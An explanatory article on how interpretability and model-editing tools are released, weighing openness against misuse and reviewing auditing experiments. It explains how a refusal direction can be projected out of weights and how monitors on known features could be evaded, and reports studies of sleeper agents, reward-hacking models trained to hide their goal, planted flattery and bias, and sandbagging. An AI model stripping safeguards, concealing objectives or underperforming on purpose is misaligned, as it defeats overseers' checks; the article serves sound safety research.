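# Staged and responsible release of AI interpretability and model-analysis tools

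## What the tools show and the ways of releasing them

Interpretability tools are methods and software for examining what happens inside an AI model between input and output. Researchers use them to work out which concepts a model represents and how it arrives at an answer, and auditors use them to look for faults that ordinary testing misses. Many of these tools can also change how a model behaves, including safety behaviour its developer trained into it. That makes them dual-use, meaning their ordinary function serves both protection and attack. Responsible release is the attempt to get such tools to people who will use them well, while limiting harmful use, by choosing what to publish, to whom and when.

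Researchers look inside AI models because testing them from the outside can miss differences in how they work. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers to every test question while computing them in different ways. One may rely on a shortcut that fails when conditions change, and the answers alone will not reveal which one does.

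### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a very large calculation. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers that each add to them, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the layers use in this calculation. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Someone who downloads a model downloads its weights. The activations are the intermediate lists of numbers in the calculation, and they change with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned parameters as implementing the steps of an algorithm, which transform the activations into an output.

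A gradient measures how much a calculation's result would change for a small change in each number that goes into it. In training, the result is the model's error and the numbers are its weights, so the gradient shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. Analysts also use gradients after training. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that take gradients with respect to the input to find the words that most influenced an answer, and others that compare gradients to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples.

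A model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients. White-box access includes these internals, while black-box access only lets a person send inputs and see outputs.

### The main kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a review is favourable, from a model's activations. The analyst runs the model on labelled texts, records the activations at one layer and fits the classifier to them. If the classifier then does well on new texts, the activations carry the property in a form that a simple formula can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it, as Barez and colleagues stress. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, so careful researchers fit probes to random labels for comparison.

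This may not matter much if a probe is used only as a warning. The survey describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in its prompt. A linear probe distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

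With a probe, the analyst has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits activations into parts without being given a list of concepts. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second is a penalty, of strength λ, on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so every activation comes out as a sum of a few active parts, known as features. People then read the texts that activate a feature most and try to name it. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal part in what the model does and that the features can vary from one training run to the next.

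An attribution graph shows which features were active for a single prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the answer. In the best-known method, the analyst replaces some of the model's components with a more readable stand-in made of sparse features and computes the strength of each link with derivatives. The stand-in only approximates the original, so the graph can miss part of the mechanism.

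Steering libraries and weight-editing tools are designed to change a model's behavior. A steering library intervenes while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer, and its effect ends when the user switches it off. A weight-editing tool changes the stored weights, so copies of the edited file include the change. To edit a fact, for instance, analysts disturb activations in different parts of the model to find the components it needs to recall the fact, then change the weights in those components.

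### One vector for reading and for steering

Tools that read a model's internals and tools that change them are less distinct than they seem. Much of the field relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many properties as directions in its activation space. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that at some layer a model produces the activations (4, 3) and (2, 5) for two favourable film reviews, and (1, 2) and (−1, 4) for two hostile ones. The favourable reviews average (3, 4) and the hostile ones (0, 3). The sentiment direction d is the difference between the two averages:

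d = (3, 4) − (0, 3) = (3, 1)

The sentiment score of a new review is the dot product of its activation with d, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the new review's activation is (3, 2), its score is 3×3 + 2×1 = 11. The two favourable reviews score 15 and 11, and the two hostile ones score 5 and 1. The cut-off is 8, halfway between the averages of the two groups, so the new review counts as favourable.

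To steer, add a multiple α of the same vector:

h′ = h + αd

With α = −1, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 1), which gives a reading of 1, the same as the more hostile of the two negative reviews. The later layers now receive (0, 1), so if the model relies on this direction, it will continue the text as though the review were negative. A smaller push of α = −0.5 brings the reading to 6, while α = −1.1 brings it to zero, which removes the direction from that activation.

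Editing the model's weights can also remove the direction d. If a matrix W writes into the activations, replacing it with W − d(dᵀW)/(d·d) leaves its output with no component along d. The edited model then runs without any steering code. Refusal removal, which edits an open-weight model so that it no longer declines harmful requests, can apply this step to a direction that tracks refusal.

Barez and colleagues note that the weights of a trained linear probe can also serve as a steering vector. An analyst who has trained a probe to detect a property therefore already has a possible way to change it.

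In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to derive sentiment directions from template film reviews in small models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families. In GPT-2, the directions given by the difference of averages and by a fitted probe were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical). They then gave the model a glowing review that broke off mid-sentence and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction. The completions became steadily more negative but stayed largely coherent.

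A direction that is good for reading sentiment can still be poor for steering it. In another test, Tigges and colleagues swapped the values along the direction between texts of opposite sentiment. When they used the difference of averages as the direction, the swap reversed the model's verdict on 82% of the template reviews, but on only 17% of phrases from a standard collection of real film reviews. A direction they had optimised specifically to change the output reversed the verdict on 53.5% of the real phrases.

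*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on 3,536 short texts built around 221 events, giving each event a good and a bad outcome and varying the tone and intended audience. The average differences between good and bad versions lined up closely with one shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For individual pairs, however, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. In the toy example, by contrast, the matched pairs differ by exactly (3, 1), so removal would leave nothing. Part of the remainder in the real models tracked tone and audience, and in Llama it could be used to change a text's tone while keeping its sentiment. A single direction is therefore a useful but incomplete account of sentiment, and an auditor who reads zero along it should not conclude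 that all trace of sentiment has gone.

### Who can run the tools

All of these tools need activations, attribution graphs also need derivatives, and weight editing needs the weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations and derivatives. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, so outsiders can apply every tool described above. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and generally returns only the output. Barez and colleagues observe that such deployments often do not let users access activations or intervene on them. A provider could compute readings for customers without handing over the weights, so the barrier is partly a policy choice.

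Ideas and code transfer between models far better than trained artefacts do. An SAE fits the activations at one location in one model. Researchers have trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4, but outsiders without the model's weights have no activations to feed into them. The large public collections of SAEs therefore cover open-weight families such as Gemma and Llama.

### What a developer can release

"Releasing a tool" can mean several different acts, and they leave the recipient with very different amounts of work.

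| What goes out | Example | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Subtract one average activation from another | Code, a model, suitable texts and skill |
| The code | Anthropic's circuit-tracing library | Weights, hardware and a target to study |
| A trained artefact | The SAEs of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 | The matching model and time to interpret the features |
| A finding about a named model | The layer and direction that track sentiment in it | The weights and a little code |
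| An altered model | A copy with that direction removed | Hardware to run it |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. Interpretability tools are a clear case of overlap, because an auditor can use an SAE to find a worrying feature and someone else can use the same SAE to suppress a protective one.

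The paper's main contribution is a scale of six levels of access to a system: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Audits and outside research become easier as access becomes more open, but risks become harder to control. The scale describes whole generative systems, but it suits tools reasonably well.

The most closed option is to keep a tool private, so that outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to show. Hosted access lets people use a tool or model on the provider's machines without receiving a copy. The provider can watch for misuse and cut users off, while users can do little beyond what the interface offers. An API, which lets other programs send requests, lets researchers do more and may add functions such as fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own examples. If people can download the tool or model, the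 provider loses most of this control, because they can modify their copies and disable the safeguards. A fully open release gives anyone access to every component, with at least basic documentation.

Gated release requires people to get approval or accept terms before they can use a hosted service or download a file. A host can later revoke access to its service, but an approved user who has downloaded a file can pass it on. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, though still a barrier to sharing.

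In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps and reviews the results of each step before taking the next. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Stability AI began in a similar way in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Such a schedule allows time for review only while the restrictions in the earlier stages remain effective.

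Releasing a tool and releasing the model it works on are separate decisions, often made by different organisations. If the model is already open and the method is as simple as subtracting two averages, keeping the code private achieves little, because a competent programmer can rewrite it from the description. Withholding a large set of SAEs is a greater obstacle to outsiders, who would have to collect the activations and pay for the training themselves.

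Coordinated disclosure applies to a specific flaw. The person who finds the flaw tells the party able to fix it first, then publishes once a fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed.

Who can use a released tool depends on more than the form of its release. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Usability covers the interfaces and skills people need. Utility is how much the component helps people once they have it, and sparse documentation can reduce it.

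Solaiman and colleagues' cost estimates show that a model can be openly available but too expensive for many groups to run. Running a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices. Full precision with the longest inputs raised the minimum to twelve. DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, needed about $256,000 of processors. Smaller distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, could run on a personal computer. A university group may therefore be legally free to examine the inside of a large model but lack the hardware to do so. Hosting an interpretability tool together with an open model would remove that obstacle for many auditors. Solaiman and colleagues caution that easy interfaces also make misuse easier for malicious users with little technical skill.

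## Arguments for and against open publication

Critics of openly publishing interpretability tools mainly worry that a better understanding of AI models may help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe, and that attackers may use the tools to disable or evade safeguards. Supporters reply that safety researchers also need the tools and that secrecy would slow their work. In 2023, safety researchers argued mainly about the pace of AI progress. The argument about attackers is older and has produced more precise ways of weighing the risks and benefits of a release.

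### The 2023 debate over AI capabilities

In this debate, "capabilities" means how well AI systems perform tasks, and "alignment" means making them pursue what their developers intend. Both sides wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities, but they disagreed about whether publishing interpretability research helped.

The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made an optimistic case in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), using an idea from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous to study defences against it are certain to create the threat but may never find the vaccine. By contrast, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without anyone having to make a dangerous virus.

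Hobbhahn gave six reasons for thinking that interpretability is more like the vaccine. People can use a new tool for alignment immediately, for instance by switching off a model it shows to be dangerous, but to make a model more capable they still have to design the improvement. The tools work on weak models, so nobody needs to build a stronger one to use them. They also work during training, before deployment. Methods developed for one kind of network often carry over to others. Automated tools might one day be fast enough to catch dangerous mechanisms as they form, though Hobbhahn doubted this would happen soon. Finally, he considered interpretability close to necessary for alignment, whereas developers can improve capabilities by trial and error.

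Hobbhahn did not claim this advantage for every result. As an example of a risky one, he gave Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples starts to handle new ones after long training. Hobbhahn thought that Nanda had been right to publish the analysis, although others might eventually use it to make training faster. Nanda replied that the work concerned toy models, which are far from the most advanced systems.

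Some safety researchers on Twitter saw H3, a new design for language models, as a capabilities advance that had come out of interpretability work. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, their concern helped prompt Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan in 2023 to write about publication. The commenter advised against drawing strong conclusions from H3 itself.

Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways in which interpretability could speed up capabilities. It could produce an insight that directly improves a model, inspire someone else's improvement, or help developers test changes faster. They knew of no direct improvement, but they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Induction heads are model components that detect a repeated sequence in a text and predict that it will continue as it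 did before. Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find this record very reassuring, because interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be of much use for anything. They expected its usefulness for alignment and for capabilities to grow together.

They therefore recommended differential publishing, which means choosing the audience for each result. Work with high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a few trusted people and organisations, while work with low potential would go to everyone. They placed specialist forums and public preprints between private documents and conference papers, with each step reaching more readers but a smaller share who care about alignment. They considered foundational insights about how networks compute risky to publish, but saw little risk in probes or another example of a known kind of mechanism. They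 favoured caution by default because nobody can take back a published idea. A run of harmless publications is also weak evidence that the next will be harmless, since a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, went further that year. He supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He wanted a network of people across organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepted that closure would hinder a young field, and he guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter for safety, researchers would stumble on serious capabilities improvements before they had solved the safety problem. He also thought keeping direct capabilities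 research private was much more important.

Hobbhahn and Chan collected replies from other researchers. One, identified only as Richard, thought that researchers should publish almost all of this work and that its risks were far down the list of concerns. Nanda thought that which research people do mattered more than whether they publish it. He wanted a large field that included academics, and he opposed secrecy and paralysis. He would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models, but he considered indirect effects too hard to trace. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, which is an extra reason to publish them. He added that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

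Much of this disagreement depends on whether researchers can recognise a dangerous insight in time. Soares's plan requires them to close the field after it has grown but before it produces something that matters. Nanda's position requires the indirect harm to stay small, though he agreed that a really successful interpretability programme would also help capabilities. Later evidence gives some support to the worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay defending the field's usefulness, credits sustained study of attention mechanisms (the parts of a model that move information between words) with many fundamental improvements to models. But much of that study was looser and more experimental than the structured analysis most common in interpretability, so it is poor evidence about any particular tool.

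Some participants also worried that future models trained on public text may learn about the tools that people use to examine them.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

Hobbhahn's "defender" is someone working on alignment, and he weighs the benefit to defenders against the danger of faster progress in capabilities. His reasons are less reassuring if the danger is a person trying to strip a model's safeguards, because a tool that works on many models without further development is just as convenient for that person. A probe can help alignment more than it helps capabilities research and still give an attacker a direction to remove from the model's activations.

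A more suitable test is whether publishing a piece of research will do more to promote its misuse or to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) present this test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and break it into factors on each side.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can use it. They have to read and understand the work, and they may need money, data or skills that the publication does not supply. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. An insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it alone, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights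 help those who cannot pay for training. A large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is closest to trained weights in this respect.

Researchers often say that their decision whether to publish makes no difference because somebody else will publish the same result soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument because if every group reasoned that way, every result would be published. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

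Publication helps defenders only if they can absorb the knowledge, and it helps them less if they already had it. An effective fix also has to exist and reach the systems at risk. Software usually meets both of these conditions. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and users receive the update over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

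Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying the norms of software security without checking these conditions. They saw this happening in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2. Critics used familiar arguments from debates about software flaws: attackers would build their own models anyway, defenders needed to study the threat, and secrecy gives poor protection. But AI-generated text and speech exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out its other benefits, such as scientific progress, and their examples are text and speech generators, so the conclusion does not transfer directly to interpretability.

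The same conditions apply to AI models. A developer that hosts a closed model can change it for every user at once, much as a website owner can. Copies of an open-weight model are more like the locks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a fix for such a model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Most public interpretability tools are for open-weight models, where fixes spread least well.

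Publishing a defence can also help attackers evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a fake news generator that its makers also used as a detector. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for SAEs. If a monitor watches publicly known features for signs of danger, attackers can look for inputs that leave those features inactive.

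### Marginal risk

Whether attackers would have succeeded anyway is the central question in the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do by other means. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the framework for open-weight models, but its six steps also suit tools:

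1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the release.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the harm, given those two baselines.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The baseline can reverse the conclusion. Releasing a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not by themselves establish an added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

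They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools to search for software flaws, and defenders could use the models too. Photo editing had long made fake sexual images possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people without expertise produce them of a chosen victim on an ordinary laptop. Both judgements date from early 2024, and the one about software flaws depended on how capable models were then.

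Tse and colleagues use marginal risk in their framework and report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so several tools may each pass a marginal-risk test but together make attacks much easier.

### A worked release decision

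The marginal-risk framework covers only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say that it has no means of trading benefits against risks and does not count the cost of withholding something useful. Subtraction supplies the missing step:

net value = gains to auditors − added harm from attackers

added harm = n × (p − q) × h

n is the number of attackers, p is their chance of success with the tool, q is their chance with the best method they would otherwise use, and h is the harm from one success. The numbers below are invented.

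Suppose a tool lets auditors find and fix faults that would otherwise cause 30 units of harm. A hundred attackers want to disable a model's safeguards. With the tool, each has a 90% chance of success, and each success causes one unit of harm. If the attackers can already fine-tune the safeguards away with an 80% chance of success, the tool adds 100 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 10 units of harm, and the net value of releasing it is 30 − 10 = +20. If their best method without the tool works only 20% of the time, the tool adds 70 units of harm and the net value is −40. Releasing the tool does more good than harm only if that method works more than 60% of the time.

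An analyst who blamed the tool for all 90 successful attacks would get −60 in both cases, and would withhold it even where release does good. The benefit to auditors needs the same scrutiny. If they could have prevented 20 of the 30 units with other methods, the tool adds only 10, and the favourable case falls from +20 to zero.

An easy tool may also attract new attackers. Suppose that 50 people who could never have fine-tuned a model start using it, also with a 90% chance of success. They add 45 units of harm, so the net benefit in the original favourable case becomes 30 − 10 − 45 = −25. A method that adds little harm as a paper can therefore add a lot as a program with a simple interface, even if experts gain almost nothing from the program.

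In the table, gating access to the tool reduces harm by keeping out 90 of the 100 attackers, but it also reduces auditors' gains by a fifth. If the tool leaks, all 100 attackers get it, while the auditors who were refused access do not use the leaked copy.

| Release (invented figures) | Next-best method works 80% of the time | Next-best method works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 − 10 = +20 | 30 − 70 = −40 |
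| Gated, and the gate holds | 24 − 1 = +23 | 24 − 7 = +17 |
| Gated, but the tool leaks | 24 − 10 = +14 | 24 − 70 = −46 |

If attackers already have a good method, gating makes little difference, and it would do worse than open release if auditors lost half their gains because of it (15 − 1 = +14). If attackers lack such a method, gating is worth 57 units for as long as the restriction holds.

### How well the premises hold

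The case for openness rests on the assumption that it brings in more auditors. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a 2025 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives this some support. CSET analysed more than 250 publications that used open language models in ways that required the weights. It identified eight broad uses, of which five were possible only with the weights, two mostly needed them and one did not. Researchers in the sample who worked with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Withholding weights therefore rules out most research on internals. But CSET chose papers that needed weights, so its count does not show how many more people audit a model once it is open, or how many of them find faults. Kapoor and colleagues similarly caution that open weights make outside scrutiny possible but do not guarantee it.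 The hardware costs described earlier are one reason it may not happen.

A second assumption is that defenders act on what they learn. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite work in which users removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how seven AI companies guarded against this in *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning*. It recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight releases it examined from DeepSeek, Google and Meta, so publishing the attack had not been enough to get a defence into those models.

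The companies may have had few effective defences to adopt. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that careful selection of training data makes models about ten times as resistant to tampering, but says current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. Tse and colleagues also rate filtering hazardous material out of training data among the most durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing information while the model runs. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, filtering is a partial fix that can spread only to new models, because it has to happen before training.

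Arguments for withholding depend on secrecy, which has often failed for model weights. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked during its staged release. Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA 1 in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that developers can hardly enforce such restrictions. An activation direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, so it is far easier to copy than a model. These cases don't show how often secrecy fails, though, because secrets that are kept attract no attention.

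Closed sharing of research is hard to arrange beyond a single organisation. When one researcher raised this during the 2023 debate, a supporter of secrecy had no better answer than to keep results within one research group, but suggested that a forum with approved readers and legal agreements might help. Such small groups would also lose much of the outside checking that Hobbhahn and Chan listed among the benefits of publishing.

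Withholding an idea is even harder once people know the result, so secrecy is most effective before the first announcement. While OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that partial publication was futile. But the students were working from OpenAI's published account, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper even if very few could have had the original insight.

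Once a method as simple as subtracting two averages has been announced, keeping its code private achieves little. Keeping a large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) private can still delay attackers without much money, but it also delays auditors in the same position.

### Disclosure without restricting the research

Barez and colleagues take a position between publishing everything openly and keeping research closed. They call interpretability techniques inherently dual-use. A published analysis of the mechanism behind a model's refusals could help someone with access to the model write requests that don't activate that mechanism. A method for correcting a model's factual errors can insert false facts just as easily.

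Advocates of responsible disclosure recommend that researchers weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes leave them unpublished. For faults in deployed models, they recommend coordinating disclosure with the developer. They also want developers to use several independent safeguards and to test them on the assumption that attackers know exactly how the safeguards work, so that safety does not depend on secrecy.

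Barez and colleagues reject the further step of restricting interpretability research itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets outsiders replicate results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. This is a judgement by researchers in the field, who do not measure how the gains to attack and defence compare.

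The position of Barez and colleagues is easiest to apply to a specific finding about a model that its developer still controls, because the developer can receive the warning and repair the model. There may be no single developer to warn about a general method, and a repair to an open-weight model may not reach every copy. They also do not say when the danger is great enough to justify withholding an analysis. Marginal risk is one way to decide, but it requires estimating how well attackers would do without the analysis.

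## Experiments on auditing with access to model internals

Publishing interpretability tools benefits auditors only if the tools help them find faults. Researchers test this in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Since the first group knows the fault, researchers can compare how often investigators find it with and without a particular tool.

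### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Later tests build on a game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They trained a language model to "reward-hack", meaning to pursue high scores from the system grading its answers instead of the behavior its developers wanted those scores to encourage. They then trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

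This result doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the three successful teams could search the model's training data as well as examine its internals, while the fourth team could do neither. Training data can reveal a fault without any examination of internals, for instance if it contains documents describing the behaviour. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed some teams with access only to the internals and others with access only to the data.

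People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools. Other researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can audit the same model from scratch as often as needed.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues applied this approach to 56 models. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback.

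The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed it. They then used two kinds of training to conceal the behaviour. The milder kind trained the model on answers that kept the behaviour secret, and the stricter kind also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining these methods gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

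The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of target and tool. Ten guesses make success easier, so the success rates are better for comparing tools than for predicting how often an auditor would identify a fault with a single guess.

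Some of the tools were black-box. Prefilling lets the auditor write the beginning of the target's answer. User persona sampling makes the target write what a user might say next, and text completion gives the target plain text to continue without a chat format. The white-box tools included SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.

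With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three black-box sampling tools made almost no difference when the agent operated them itself. When a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user persona sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. No white-box tool did as well overall.

The white-box tools helped with some models. For document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the five tools, a steering vector meant to make the target more honest, lowered the rate by 11 points, so the other four averaged about 51%. For conversation-trained models with the same concealment, the white-box tools had little effect on average. With stricter concealment, their average was 3.5 points below chat alone for document-trained models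 and 3.8 points below it for conversation-trained ones. Conversation-trained models with stricter concealment were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points for them.

The results behind these averages vary widely between behaviours. One set of models expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when a user mentions specific legislation. The table shows how often the agent discovered this behaviour in the document-trained version with the milder concealment.

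| Extra tool | Needs internals? | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 1 |
| SAE | Yes | 8 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 14 |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | No | 15 |
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed that features related to AI governance and criticism of government were active, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. An auditor who could only chat with the model would probably have missed it. However, the agent did even better with two tools that don't require access to model internals.

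In other cases, a tool found relevant evidence but did not help the auditor. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Honesty steering instead often made models admit to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

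Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the SAEs and activation oracles heavily before the agent could use it. They expect that more capable agents may need less filtering. The white-box tools may therefore work better with a more capable agent, but so might the black-box tools.

The white-box tools may also have been at a disadvantage because the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, where a behaviour that appears only in a particular situation may leave little trace. For example, none of the white-box tools helped the agent find the favourable treatment of Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with generated prompts revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the target kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

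In another respect, the test probably overstates how well the tools work. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. A planted fault may therefore be easier to see than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. The training format can also help black-box tools. Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much interpretability tools help an AI agent, notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring ones.

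"Black-box" access here means more than ordinary chat. To use the best tools, an auditor must be able to write part of the target's answer or send it text without the chat format. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model could let auditors do the same through hosted access, without giving them the model's weights or activations.

### When a model hides what it can do

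Black-box tools did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately score below their real ability. A developer might give such a model too few safeguards because tests made it look harmless.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that these models still had the ability. The others were healthy but could be given odd habits to confuse the auditors. The earlier game of Marks and colleagues included no healthy models, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms.

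A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, which allowed 80 person-hours, it could also train the models on a few correct answers.

The blue team misjudged most of the models in both phases. Black-box methods failed to identify sandbagging and made benign models look suspicious. Probes did better. They correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false alarms. The team had trouble checking and calibrating the probe readings, so it did not know how far to trust them.

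Training worked best, and a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore every sandbagging model to full performance. Training also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, and they regard detection as an unsolved problem.

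Black-box tools probably did well in AuditBench because most of its hidden behaviours show up in the model's answers once someone asks the right question. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers that can look like those of a weaker model, so its outputs contain much less evidence. Access to internals is likely to be most valuable for faults of this kind. But the training method doesn't require interpreting activations, and a provider could offer it through a fine-tuning service.

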